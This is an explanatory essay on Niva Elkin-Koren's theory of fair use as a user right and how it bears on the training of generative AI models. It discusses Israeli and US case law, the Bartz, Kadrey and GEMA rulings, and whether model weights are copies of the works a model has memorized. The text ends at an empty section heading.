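# Niva Elkin-Koren on fair use, copyright and the training of generative AI

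## Fair use as a right of users

Niva Elkin-Koren, an Israeli professor of law, holds that copyright exists to serve the public and that fair use is a right of users. Fair use is an open-ended rule in US and Israeli law that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works, which courts identify by weighing four factors. In her work on generative AI, most of it written with other lawyers and with computer scientists, she applies the same view to machines. She argues that copyright should stop a model from taking an author's original expression but leave it free to learn ideas, facts and expression too generic for any author to own.

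Elkin-Koren has taught at Tel Aviv University since 2020, after 25 years at the University of Haifa, where she founded a centre for law and technology. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she earned her doctorate at Stanford in 1995 with a dissertation on copyright reform in the digital era. In 2006 and 2007 she represented Israel's universities in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, while a committee debated the bill that introduced fair use. By March 2023 she was lecturing on how to rethink copyright in generative AI models.

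### What copyright protects and what fair use permits

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive rights to copy it, publish it, perform or broadcast it, put it online and adapt it. Israeli law defines copying broadly. As Elkin-Koren notes in *The New Frontiers Of User Rights* (2016), it includes storing a work by any technological means and making a temporary copy. A separate exception covers transient copies that serve a lawful use and have no significant economic value of their own.

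These rights protect only expression, meaning how an author has put something, and leave the ideas, facts and methods in the work free for everyone to use. Both countries have written this idea–expression distinction into their statutes. For example, anyone may write a novel whose detective turns out to be the murderer, but not by copying the chapters of an earlier novel with that twist. Cases between these two are harder to decide, because a plot can be so detailed that judges treat it as expression.

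Fair use comes into play once somebody has taken protected expression without a licence. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act of 1976 directs courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the work used;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the work's value or its potential market.

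No single factor decides a case, and a defendant need not win a majority of them. Since 1994, when the Supreme Court ruled on a parody in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, American judges have come to ask above all whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. Elkin-Koren and Netanel (2020), in *Transplanting Fair Use Across the Globe*, cite a count by the legal scholar Jiarui Liu: where courts found a use transformative, they went on to find it fair 94% of the time. (Neil Netanel teaches copyright law at the University of California, Los Angeles.)

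Until 2008, Israeli courts applied the British Copyright Act of 1911, whose "fair dealing" exception covered only listed purposes such as research, criticism and review. The Supreme Court loosened this exception in 1993, in a case about a cartoonist who had drawn Donald Duck in a kibbutz hat. The judges read "criticism" to include satire and borrowed the four factors of American fair use to test fairness, though the cartoonist still lost. The Knesset replaced the exception with section 19 of the Copyright Act of 2007.

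Section 19 permits fair use "for purposes such as" private study, research, criticism, review, journalism, quotation and teaching, and its four factors closely follow the American ones. In the United States the listed purposes are only examples, but an Israeli defendant must first show a purpose that is on the list or resembles something on it before the court considers fairness. The Israeli text also omits the American reference to commercial use, and it lets the Minister of Justice define by regulation uses that count as fair, a power no minister had used by 2020. The Ministry of Justice relied on section 19 in its 2022 opinion on machine learning, while US judges have been applying section 107 to the training of AI models.

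Generative AI can involve copying in three places. A developer copies works to train a model. The trained model may hold some of those works in a form that makes the model itself a copy. An output may also reproduce protected expression from the training data. Each raises a separate legal question, so a developer whose training was lawful can still face a claim over an output.

### The argument for user rights

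Elkin-Koren's theory is much older than these disputes, and it begins with democracy. Her article *Cyberlaw and Social Change* (1996) proposed a "democratic approach" to copyright in cyberspace. Twenty years later she cited it for the first premise of her case, that people need access to knowledge to be active citizens, make informed choices and take part in politics. Access, as she uses the term, includes the freedom to rearrange a work, change it, give it a new meaning and pass it on in conversation, as well as permission to read it. She argues that opinion is less likely to follow a governing party's line or the speech of corporations where everybody can speak and be heard.

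The next premise is that legislators grant copyright to promote the creation of new works for the public's benefit. The US Constitution states the same purpose when it empowers Congress to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Paying authors is one way to achieve this, and Elkin-Koren considers it equally important that users have enough freedom to read, learn from, share and transform existing works. If both serve the same purpose, the freedom to make fair use of a work without a licence follows from copyright policy itself, rather than being a favour from the owner, and it limits the owner's monopoly.

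Not everyone will accept the premise about copyright's purpose. Nair (2012), in *Canada and Israel*, contrasts the Anglo-American view of copyright as a means to social wellbeing with the continental European view of it as a natural right of the creator, and finds traces of both in Israeli law. On the continental view, the author's claim does not depend on what the public gains from it. Even a reader who shares Elkin-Koren's view of the purpose could reject her conclusion if they think that payment is the main reason books get written and that exceptions should therefore stay small. Her argument depends on the claim of equal importance, which is partly an empirical claim about what makes people create.

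### What changes when fair use is a right

By 2016, Elkin-Koren thought that fair use had lost much of its value as a mere defence, because so few disputes reached a courtroom. In court, it can seem to matter little whether fair use is a right or a defence, since the defendant pays nothing if either succeeds. She and Sharon Bar-Ziv counted 687 copyright lawsuits in Israel between 2010 and 2013, about 40% of them over online infringement. Defendants in the online cases raised fair use only 11% of the time. From July 2011 to December 2013, Google received 7,091 requests to remove Israeli pages from its search results. A request costs far less than a lawsuit, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but they do show where owners went to enforce their rights.

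Fair use had little place there. In an experiment from the same research, the team uploaded a home video of a toddler singing part of a copyrighted song and then sent complaints about it. The team considered the video clearly fair use. A quarter of the sites that had accepted the video took it down.

Elkin-Koren draws several practical consequences from calling fair use a right. First, an owner could not remove the public's freedom by prohibiting fair use in a licence, and courts would have grounds to strike down terms of use that unfairly restrict it. This would apply to website terms that forbid AI training, where the training would otherwise be fair.

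Treating fair use as a right of users would also change takedown notices. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a US appeals court considered a 29-second video of toddlers dancing to a Prince song, which YouTube had removed at the request of the music company Universal. American law requires the sender of a takedown notice to state a good-faith belief that the law does not authorize the use. The judges held that fair use is "authorized by law", so an owner must consider it before sending a notice. This duty is light, because the inquiry need not be "searching or intensive" and an owner who considers fair use but honestly gets it wrong is not liable. Elkin-Koren wants to go further and have platforms build fair use checks into their automatic filters, an idea she calls "fair use by design".

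Calling fair use a right also affects people who help users, and how generously judges read copyright exceptions. Canada's Supreme Court called fair dealing a user's right in 2004 and concluded that courts must not interpret it restrictively. Canadian judges later held that "research" includes listening to samples before buying music, and that "private study" includes copies a teacher makes for a class.

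### The objection from Israel's Supreme Court

Israel's Supreme Court rejected the theory that fair use is a right of users in 2012, in a case where the English Premier League had asked the courts to identify an anonymous person who streamed its football matches. The judges agreed that fair use keeps a balance within copyright between rewarding authors and enriching the public domain, but thought a defence could keep that balance. The Act of 2007 calls fair use a "permitted use", but they did not think this made it a right equivalent to copyright. On their view, fair use limits what the owner can sue for but gives the user no claim against anybody.

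Elkin-Koren's reply rests partly on her account of copyright's purpose and partly on the same court's decisions a year later. *Telran v. Charlton* (2013) concerned a company that sold cards for decoding foreign broadcasts of World Cup matches. The court held that merely watching a broadcast does not infringe copyright, so the seller had not contributed to an infringement. Justice Zilbertal added that the result would be the same if viewers made copies that fair use covered, because the law allows fair use and there is then "no infringement to 'contribute' to". In *Safecom v. Raviv*, later that year, the court endorsed this approach, noted that its judges disagreed and suggested that a larger panel settle the matter. Calling fair use a right does not guarantee that a user's copying will qualify, and in *Safecom* the court found that copying technical drawings for a patent application was not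 fair use.

Nair had called the choice between defence and right "a matter of perspective". The 2013 rulings suggest that the choice matters more than that, but they do not establish all of Elkin-Koren's position. Legal theorists distinguish a liberty, where a person does no wrong by acting, from a claim, where somebody else owes that person something. *Telran* supports treating fair use as a liberty. *Lenz* comes closer to a claim, since the owner must at least consider fair use before sending a takedown notice, but the judges based that duty on the wording of the statute governing such notices. Elkin-Koren's point about licences needs a stronger rule that protects fair use even when the user has accepted a contract restricting it, and she cites no ruling that went so far. The objection is therefore wrong about whether fair users infringe, but remains largely persuasive about what others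 owe them.

### How fair use fared in Israel

Critics of fair use had a more practical worry, that judges outside the United States would allow almost any copying. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, a lobby for American film, music, software and publishing companies, warned Israel that people might take the new factors as "a free ticket to copy", with "disastrous consequences". It argued that Israeli courts lacked the decades of precedent that restrained American courts. Israel's government answered that its judges would look to the American cases.

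Elkin-Koren and Netanel tested both predictions. They collected all 55 reported rulings in which an Israeli court decided a fair use claim during the first ten years of section 19, from May 2008 to May 2018. For comparison, they examined 185 American rulings from the same decade. They recorded who won and which considerations the judges discussed, then looked for correlations between the two.

| | Israel | United States |
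|---|---|---|
| Rulings examined | 55 | 185 |
| Court accepted fair use | 29% | 49% |
| Court rejected fair use | 71% | 41% |
| Court accepted fair use after finding the use commercial | under 10% | about 50% |
| Court discussed transformative use by name | 15% | 83% |

Israeli judges rejected fair use far more often than American judges did. They also counted commercial use more heavily against defendants, although the lobby had feared that the Israeli text would encourage such use. The government's forecast was largely wrong too. Only two of the 55 rulings cited any American fair use precedent, and nearly 40% did not expressly apply any of the four factors. Israeli judges also gave weight to matters that hardly figure in American cases, such as whether the defendant had credited the author. They rejected fair use in 21 of the 22 cases where the defendant had not done so properly.

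The gap between 29% and 49% is weaker evidence than it looks. Reported rulings leave out settlements, licences and people who never copied anything for fear of a lawsuit. Different kinds of cases may also reach judgment in the two countries, because costs and damages differ. The authors reread the 39 Israeli rulings that rejected fair use and judged that American courts would have rejected it in the vast majority too, though they call this exercise somewhat speculative. The American rate also fell to 35.5% in the last two years of the period. Fifty-five rulings from one common-law country cannot show what judges elsewhere would do, but they are enough to refute the claim that open-ended fair use must lead to unrestrained copying. The authors take no position on whether fair use promotes innovation.

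Defendants mostly lost over a decade of cases, a discouraging record for user rights. It supports Elkin-Koren's 2016 argument that putting fair use into a statute only begins the struggle over unlicensed use. The record would also have worried any company hoping to train a commercial model under section 19, since Israeli courts had yet to rule on mass digitization or similar technical uses. The Supreme Court eased one of the obstacles in 2019, when it allowed an Israeli coffee company to parody Nespresso's television advertisements. The judges held that courts must still consider whether a use is commercial, but must give that less weight than whether it is transformative.

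## Is copying works to train a model fair use?

In her papers on generative AI, Elkin-Koren and her co-authors lean towards the view that copying works for training is fair use. They discuss the question briefly, as a preliminary to models and outputs, and rely mostly on other people's scholarship and court rulings. Two of the three main papers predate the American rulings of 2025, which contain both the best support for her view and the most serious objection to it.

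### From "compelling arguments" to "likely permissible"

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, first released in 2023, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024) find "compelling arguments" that copying for training "might be considered fair use". (Uri Hacohen is a legal scholar at Tel Aviv University, and the other two authors work in computer science and mathematics.) They cite the American legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey for the arguments, but "compelling" is their own judgment, and "might" leaves the conclusion open.

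Lemley and Casey proposed in 2021 that machine learning systems should generally be free to train on a database whether or not copyright covers its contents. They called this "fair learning". Lemley cites the proposal in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024). He discloses there that he represents Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in two of the lawsuits.

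Hacohen and Elkin-Koren are more neutral in *Copyright Regenerated* (2024). They write that both sides in the lawsuits have "persuasive arguments" and report that scholars are split over training. Oren Bracha, they note, thinks training should not count as infringement at all, so a developer would not need fair use, while Benjamin Sobel doubts that earlier rulings in favour of computerized copying extend to machine learning. They say their own proposal, a way of measuring how original a work is, would not settle the matter.

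*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) has the most confident wording. It says that courts and commentators "generally agree" that training copies are "likely permissible under fair use". It cites two court rulings and six scholarly publications for this consensus, but does not itself apply the four fair use factors to training. The claim also fits poorly with the paper's introduction, which says that scholars disagree and that courts diverge, though this may be partly because the introduction covers the deployment of models as well as training. "Generally agree" is still too strong for the American position in 2025, because one of the judges cited thought that unlicensed training would be illegal in most cases.

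### The analogy with human learning

The argument behind these statements starts from the idea–expression distinction. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren describe an artist who wants to paint in an impressionist style. She looks at impressionist paintings, works out rules about technique, light and composition, and applies them to her own picture. She owes the earlier painters nothing, because copyright permits people to learn ideas and styles from protected works. A generative model also extracts recurring patterns from existing works and uses them to produce new ones. On this argument, the model should be as free to learn these things as the artist is.

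The paper notes a limit to this comparison. Human learning happens in the mind, while a model's developer has to make digital copies of the works. Copyright law gives authors control over copying but not over reading, so an artist who learns from others' works needs no defence, but the developer does. The analogy doesn't change the fact that the developer made copies, but it offers a reason to excuse them, since they serve learning.

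The US Copyright Office, the agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress, rejected the analogy between training a model and human learning in its May 2025 report on generative AI training. It pointed out that a student could not rely on fair use to copy every book in a library for her education, and would have to buy or borrow them. The Office added that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training starts from perfect copies that a computer can analyse almost instantly.

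The student example is a fair objection because it shows that a purpose of learning does not excuse every kind of copying at every scale, and human readers do usually get their books from somebody who paid for them. The point about imperfect impressions is weaker because it concerns how much a model retains, not what the developer copied. A model could be trained on perfect copies and retain almost nothing of any single book.

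Training also poses a particular difficulty for Elkin-Koren because her theory of user rights protects learning on the grounds that citizens and authors need it. A model has no such need, so the benefit must reach the public through the people who use the model. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren believe it does, writing that these tools augment artists' creativity and "democratize the creative profession". The case for training therefore depends on what the tools do for human creators as a whole, including those whose work the model learned from.

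### The Google Books precedent

Google scanned millions of books from university libraries, many of them in copyright, to build a database that anyone could search. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a US federal appeals court held that this was fair use. Elkin-Koren and colleagues use the case as their example of why training might be fair use too. They explain the ruling with legal scholar Matthew Sag's principle that copying expressive works for a non-expressive purpose should not count as infringement. Google copied whole books, but it used the copies to tell people which books contained their search terms.

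The ruling depended partly on the fact that Google showed searchers only short snippets. The authors who sued argued that a determined reader could collect enough snippets to reconstruct a book. Elkin-Koren and colleagues stress that the court dismissed this worry only because Google had taken steps to prevent it, such as limiting the number of snippets and blocking certain pages. By the same reasoning, a developer who stops a model from reproducing its training data has a better claim to fair use than one who does not.

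But Google's search tool sent readers to books, whereas a language model can write something for them to read instead. Sobel's doubts concern this step from non-expressive copying to machine learning. A developer trains a generative model on novels partly so that it can produce good prose, so the purpose is harder to describe as non-expressive. *Authors Guild v. Google* therefore shows that copying millions of entire works can be fair use, but it does not settle cases where the result competes with those works.

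### The Israeli Ministry of Justice opinion

Israel's government took a firmer position than the one in Elkin-Koren's papers. The Ministry of Justice published its opinion on machine learning on 18 December 2022, according to The Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a guide for lawyers. As the American copyright lawyer Jonathan Band describes its reasoning, the ministry began with the practical problem that training takes an immense number of works, which will almost always include material belonging to "multitudes of third parties". It hoped that removing the legal uncertainty would help Israeli companies compete.

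The ministry then examined three exceptions in the Copyright Act of 2007:

- **Fair use (section 19).** The ministry thought that this would typically cover training. Building a training database counts as study and research, which satisfies the Israeli requirement of a suitable purpose, and the use is transformative. The ministry relied here on *Authors Guild v. Google* and on articles by American scholars.
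- **Incidental use (section 22).** Some projects might also qualify under this exception for incidental uses of a work.
- **Transient copies (section 26).** A developer who deletes the works when training ends may be able to rely on this exception. One who keeps the dataset for the next model would have more trouble.

The opinion makes an exception for a dataset made up only of one author's works, where the developer wants to compete with that author in her existing markets. It also does not address outputs. Herzog's *Ministry of Justice Opinion on the Use of Copyrighted Works* (2023), a client note from an Israeli law firm, describes the result as general permission "apart from exceptional cases".

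The opinion does not bind judges, though Band reports that Israeli copyright experts expected courts to give it significant weight. A developer could not rely on that, because Israeli courts had often rejected fair use and had rarely cited the American precedents on which the ministry drew. The Nespresso ruling of 2019, however, is more encouraging. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), another guide for lawyers, reported that Israel had no decided or pending copyright cases about AI. Elkin-Koren and colleagues cite the opinion among their sources on whether training is lawful but do not discuss its reasoning.

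The ministry made an exception for single-author datasets, evidently because it thought that competition with the author could defeat fair use. It is not obvious why fair use should then protect a developer who copies ten thousand novelists and competes with all of them. One reason may be that a model trained on a single author learns what is distinctive about her, while a model trained on thousands mostly learns what they have in common, which none of them owns. This would fit Elkin-Koren's view of generic expression, but it does not show that the novelists would lose fewer sales.

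### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training was fair use within two days of each other in June 2025. In each case, authors had sued a company for using their books to train language models. Both companies won on training, but the judges disagreed sharply about why.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's use of copied books to train its model Claude "quintessentially transformative" and compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. The authors suing Anthropic did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users, which Alsup likened to Google's limits on snippets. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought, because the company destroyed the paper copies and replaced each with a single digital one.

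However, Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites to build a permanent library. Alsup treated this as a separate use and held that it was not fair, whatever the company later did with some of the files. Although Anthropic had won on training, it agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the authors' claims over how it got the books.

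In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that the use was highly transformative. He considered it relevant that Meta had taken books from pirate libraries, but this did not decide the case because Meta had downloaded them to train its models. He ruled for Meta because the authors had brought no meaningful evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He warned that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general, and that developers would probably need permission in most cases.

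Haviv and colleagues cite both rulings. In discussing training, they report that Alsup approved the training and the scanning but omit his decision on the pirated library and Chhabria's warning, which both bear directly on the claim that training copies are "likely permissible". A careful version of that claim would add that the developer should have acquired the works lawfully, given *Bartz*, and that the authors must have failed to prove harm to their market, given *Kadrey*.

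*The New York Times v. OpenAI* could test that last condition better than either case. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in December 2023, alleging that they had trained chatbots on millions of its articles to produce competing content. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let most of the copyright claims proceed but did not decide whether the training was fair use. A news publisher may be able to show harm more easily than a novelist, because a reader who gets the day's news from a chatbot has less reason to visit the newspaper's site.

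### Market dilution

Chhabria's warning rested on market dilution, the theory that a model can harm the market for the works it was trained on by flooding it with competing works, even if none of the new works copies anything. The theory relies on the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market effects. A model trained on romance novels can help one person produce many more of them quickly. Readers have limited time and money, so some human authors will sell less. Chhabria thought this would hardly affect Agatha Christie's sales but might prevent the next Agatha Christie from finding enough readers to keep writing.

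Alsup had rejected much the same argument. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing works, and reasoned that copyright does not protect authors against this kind of competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets a single person generate countless books in a fraction of the time.

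A month before either ruling, the Copyright Office accepted dilution as a form of market harm in a report that does not bind the courts. It acknowledged that it was entering "uncharted territory", but found the wording of the fourth factor broad enough to include such harm. The Office expected some training uses to be fair, especially noncommercial research whose outputs do not reproduce the works. But it thought a company goes beyond established fair use when it copies vast numbers of works commercially to produce content that competes with them, above all if it obtained the works illegally.

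Haviv and colleagues, including Elkin-Koren, reply to the theory without naming it. They accept that worries about consent, compensation and large-scale copying are "legitimate", but consider them "analytically distinct from copyright infringement". They think compensation and market substitution "may warrant separate regulatory or contractual solutions", while copyright courts should concentrate on whether an output takes protected expression.

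This argument works for consent, because fair use by definition needs none, but not for market substitution. Developers copy protected works during training, as the paper itself says, and they need fair use to excuse it. The fourth fair use factor requires courts to consider market harm. Alsup's reply is better: harm from lawful competition should not count. This reply rests on the idea–expression distinction. If a model takes only what nobody owns, an author who loses sales to its outputs is in the same position as one who loses them to a talented rival. Chhabria answers that the rival did not have to copy the author's book without permission in order to compete.

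Elkin-Koren cannot easily set dilution aside, because she holds that copyright exists to promote the creation of new works for the public's benefit. Elkin-Koren and Perel, in *בינה מלאכותית* ("Artificial Intelligence"), their 2025 introduction to a Hebrew volume on AI and law, observe that generative AI has made creating works cheaper and more accessible. They ask, without answering, whether the need for copyright and its scope should change as a result. Dan Burk, an American scholar they cite, argues that the case for copyright weakens as creation gets cheaper. But a novel that takes a person two years to write is still expensive to produce, and dilution would reduce what the writer earns from it. If copyright is judged by its results, it matters whether people end up with more good books or fewer. Nobody proved either in *Kadrey*, so for now dilution remains a strong objection in principle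 with little evidence behind it.

### Lost licence fees and large companies

Authors also argue that they lose the fee a developer would have paid for permission to train. Both judges rejected this argument in June 2025, and Chhabria explained that it is circular. An author loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what fair use is supposed to decide. The Copyright Office was more receptive and would count lost fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Such markets exist for some works, and in May 2025 *The New York Times* agreed to license its journalism to Amazon for use in AI. It is harder to imagine a developer negotiating with the owner of every blog post and photograph on the web, which is the kind of difficulty the Israeli ministry had in mind. The argument is therefore strongest for publishers with large collections to license.

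Another complaint is that an argument about user rights benefits some of the world's largest companies. Elkin-Koren developed her theory for readers, teachers and parents who upload videos of their children, but the defendants in these cases are companies that sell access to their models or build them into other products. Chhabria had little sympathy for the claim that paying authors would stop the technology. He thought that if the companies need the books as badly as they say, and expect to earn billions from them, they would find a way to pay.

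Others have answered this complaint more directly than she has. Carys Craig, a Canadian copyright scholar, argues in *The AI-Copyright Trap* (2025) that stronger copyright would satisfy a small group of powerful interests and harm the vulnerable creators who hope it will protect them. A duty to license could also shut out universities and small developers, since only rich companies could afford the fees. This is a good argument against making every developer buy licences, but it does not show that authors should get nothing. Martin Senftleben, whom Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite among the sceptics, has proposed a levy on the use of generative AI to pay human authors. A levy would not let any single owner veto training, so it fits the user-rights view better than licensing. Haviv and colleagues leave room for such a scheme when they mention separate rules on pay, though they do not name one.

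## Is a trained model a copy of the works it learned from?

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If those weights count as a copy of a novel, the developer may infringe copyright by keeping or distributing the model, even if the training was lawful. Filtering the novel out of the model's outputs would not remove the copy.

Whether a trained model is a copy matters more in Europe than in the United States. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that American developers can appeal to fair use, whereas EU law has specific exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of works). A model that counts as a copy might still be lawful in the United States but not be covered by any exception in Germany.

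In a February 2026 paper, Haviv and colleagues, including Elkin-Koren, argue that existing experiments do not show that a model contains a copy of its training data. They accept that some models do contain one. A nearest-neighbour algorithm, for example, classifies new items by comparing them with stored examples, so its parameters are the training data.

### Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition

The view they oppose comes mainly from Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor. On their definition, a model has memorized something if four conditions hold:

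1. Somebody could reconstruct the material from the model, by prompting it or by any other means.
2. The result would be an exact or nearly exact copy.
3. The copy would cover a substantial portion of the original.
4. The original is one specific piece of the training data.

"Any other means" is deliberately broad and includes methods not yet invented. The other conditions narrow the definition. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist. The model produced a slightly grainy version of a photograph of her from the training data, which Cooper and Grimmelmann count as memorization. They do not count an AI image of Darth Vader in a bike accident in Telford, because the training data contained no such picture and the model must have combined things it had learned separately.

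The prompt does not contain the photograph of Lotz, and countless other pictures would have suited the same prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore conclude that the model encodes the photograph, even though nobody can see it by inspecting the weights. In their view, extraction reveals a copy that already exists, because the memorization happened during training.

The US copyright statute defines copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". A disc with a film on it is a copy even though nobody can watch the film by looking at the disc, and even if the film is at a lower resolution. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that, by the same reasoning, a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. They note that *The New York Times* makes a similar claim about OpenAI's GPT models and seems to rely on that claim in asking for the models to be destroyed.

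Cooper and Grimmelmann do not say that every such copy infringes. A model might have memorized an alphabetical list of the fifty states, which nobody owns, or a Virginia Woolf novel whose copyright has expired. The copy may also be licensed or fair use. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) opens with their definition.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's models in a case brought by GEMA, a music rights organisation. The official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), dates the ruling to 11 November 2025. Haviv and colleagues list it under 2024, perhaps because of its file number, 42 O 14139/24.

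The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The judges compared these outputs with the originals to decide whether the models had memorized the lyrics. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a commentary by the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, they thought the texts were too long and complex, and overlapped too much, for the match to be a coincidence. They held that memorization is reproduction under German law because it fixes the work physically and lets people perceive it indirectly. It was enough that suitable tools could make the work perceptible again with some probability.

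The court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the exception for text and data mining. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court applied the exception to the copies made in preparing training data but not to the training of the model. The law firm CMS explains that training had incorporated the lyrics themselves, not just abstract information about them. Elkin-Koren also wants models to learn ideas and patterns without taking original expression. The court drew the same distinction but applied it to the model's weights, whereas she and her co-authors would apply it to outputs.

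The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an appeal is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. In a later case, the lower court also ordered the developer of a music-generating model to stop copying several songs for training, even in the United States (LG München I, 2026).

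*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, objects that the Munich judges inferred a copy from small fragments, such as a chorus of 25 words. It adds that, by one estimate, language models store only about 3.6 bits per parameter. The point about fragments is fair, since reproducing a short chorus is little evidence that the model retained the rest of the song. The estimate helps OpenAI less, because a low average does not show that a particular song is missing. At 3.6 bits each, a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes, far more than nine songs need.

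### What extraction can prove

Haviv and colleagues say that a model can infringe without memorization, since an image generator can draw a recognisable Super Mario without reproducing any particular picture from its training data. They also say that memorization does not always infringe, since a model may have retained only a phone number or a book title, which copyright does not protect. Both points are correct, and Cooper and Grimmelmann would agree with them, as their examples of Darth Vader and the fifty states show. The two sides disagree about whether memorization makes the model a copy, lawful or not.

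Haviv and colleagues begin with learning theory, where mathematicians have proved that for some tasks a model must retain information about its training examples to learn well. Many of these proofs show that some information remains but not whether it is protected expression or only facts and ideas. Other results are conditional. In one, almost all the information in the training data remains in the model, but only someone who already knows how such data is distributed could recover it. Haviv and colleagues are right that no theorem of this kind shows that a model contains a copy of a novel.

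Extraction studies provide more direct evidence because they produce text that people can compare with the original. Cooper, Mark Lemley and others extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from language models whose weights are public. Milad Nasr and others recovered passages, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long (100 tokens are about 75 words), from commercial models.

Haviv and colleagues reply that the testers already knew what they were looking for; the *Gatsby* prompts, for example, came from *The Great Gatsby*. They also cite three cautions from Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who pioneered such tests: the studies were about private information, did not measure typical behaviour, and gave lower bounds on what a model retains. But a lower bound means that the model may retain more than the testers found. Carlini, whom Cooper and Grimmelmann quote, thinks the only possible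 explanation for the photograph of Lotz is that the model stored it.

A tester who types the opening of a chapter gives the model a starting point but does not supply the next page. If the model continues for several hundred words exactly as the author wrote them, nearly all of that text must come from the weights. Running the prompt many times and keeping the best result changes little, because choosing one output from 1,000 adds at most ten bits of information, about enough to specify a word or two of English.

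The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *Times* lawsuit by claiming that a toothpick contains the newspaper's lead article, if one measures it precisely enough and translates the number into English. But the instructions for measuring the toothpick would have to contain the whole article, so the text would come from the instructions and not from the toothpick. When a short prompt yields a long passage, most of the text has to come from the model.

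The objection from prior knowledge is stronger when a tester supplies pages of text to get back a sentence, or when any fluent writer might have continued the same way. It would help if extraction studies reported how much the tester supplied, as Haviv and colleagues recommend. But prior knowledge cannot explain the longest passages extracted in these studies, and the Munich court relied on simple prompts.

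### Files, keys and brain scans

Haviv and colleagues use four comparisons to argue that courts dealing with earlier technologies cared more about whether people could retrieve a work from an object than about whether the information was somewhere inside it.

A PDF or MP3 is a copy because standard software can reproduce the work from it. The reproduction need not be exact, since an MP3 usually discards part of the original recording. With a model, reproduction is not guaranteed, because the same prompt can give different results and much of what the model has learned never comes out as recognisable text. But a chatbot is also standard software, and its users need no special skill to ask for a song. Haviv and colleagues want future tests to work like an "oblivious PDF reader", one that has no prior information about the file it opens. A prompt that only names a song comes close to meeting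 that standard.

They say that an encrypted PDF is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key, although it contains as much information as the readable version. This is a good argument against Cooper and Grimmelmann's phrase "any means", which would cover text that no known method can retrieve. It does not help a developer whose model reproduces a work in response to simple prompts. Such a prompt is like a key that anyone can guess, and few people would deny that an encrypted book is a copy if the key is its title.

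Another comparison is with a hard drive whose file has been deleted. An expert may be able to rebuild the file using invasive techniques and some prior knowledge of its contents. Haviv and colleagues point out that a successful reconstruction does not distinguish this drive from one that still stores the file openly. The comparison fits studies in which researchers work hard to extract a few sentences, but it fits ordinary prompting badly because the user needs no invasive technique. It is also less favourable than it seems, since a deleted file's contents often stay on the drive until something overwrites them. A recovery program can restore such a file without any prior knowledge of it, so the drive arguably held a copy all along.

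The most striking of the four examples is **brain scans**, from which researchers have reconstructed pictures that people were looking at. Nobody would say that the brain contained a copy of the picture. The reconstruction software had trained on natural images and filled in whatever the scan left unclear. If a tester used a second model to complete fragments from the first, there would be the same doubt about where the detail came from. In ordinary extraction, however, no outside software fills the gaps, so the detail comes from the model under test. The law also treats a recording of a poem as a copy, but not a person who knows the poem by heart, however perfectly she recites it. So the example works only if a model resembles a brain more than a recording, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

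### The user's act

Haviv and colleagues also argue that extraction depends on the user, who chooses the prompt and decides to start the process. They cite American rulings that require a deliberate act before somebody is directly liable for copying. *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004) concerned photographs that users had posted on a property website. The court held that owning a machine that others use for illegal copying is not enough to make the owner directly liable. In *Cablevision*, a cable company let subscribers record television programmes on its servers. The court held that the subscribers made the recordings because they pressed the button and the system only carried out their commands.

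These cases are about who made a copy, not whether one existed. Cablevision's servers plainly held recordings. If a model contains a copy of a song, that copy was made during training, when the developer chose the data and ran the process, before any user had typed anything. The user's act is therefore relevant to a copy in the output but has little bearing on one in the weights.

Even for outputs, the argument has limits. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the Munich court refused to shift liability to users who had entered only simple prompts. The case for blaming the user is stronger if she pastes in half an article and keeps trying until the rest appears.

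### Getty Images v. Stability AI

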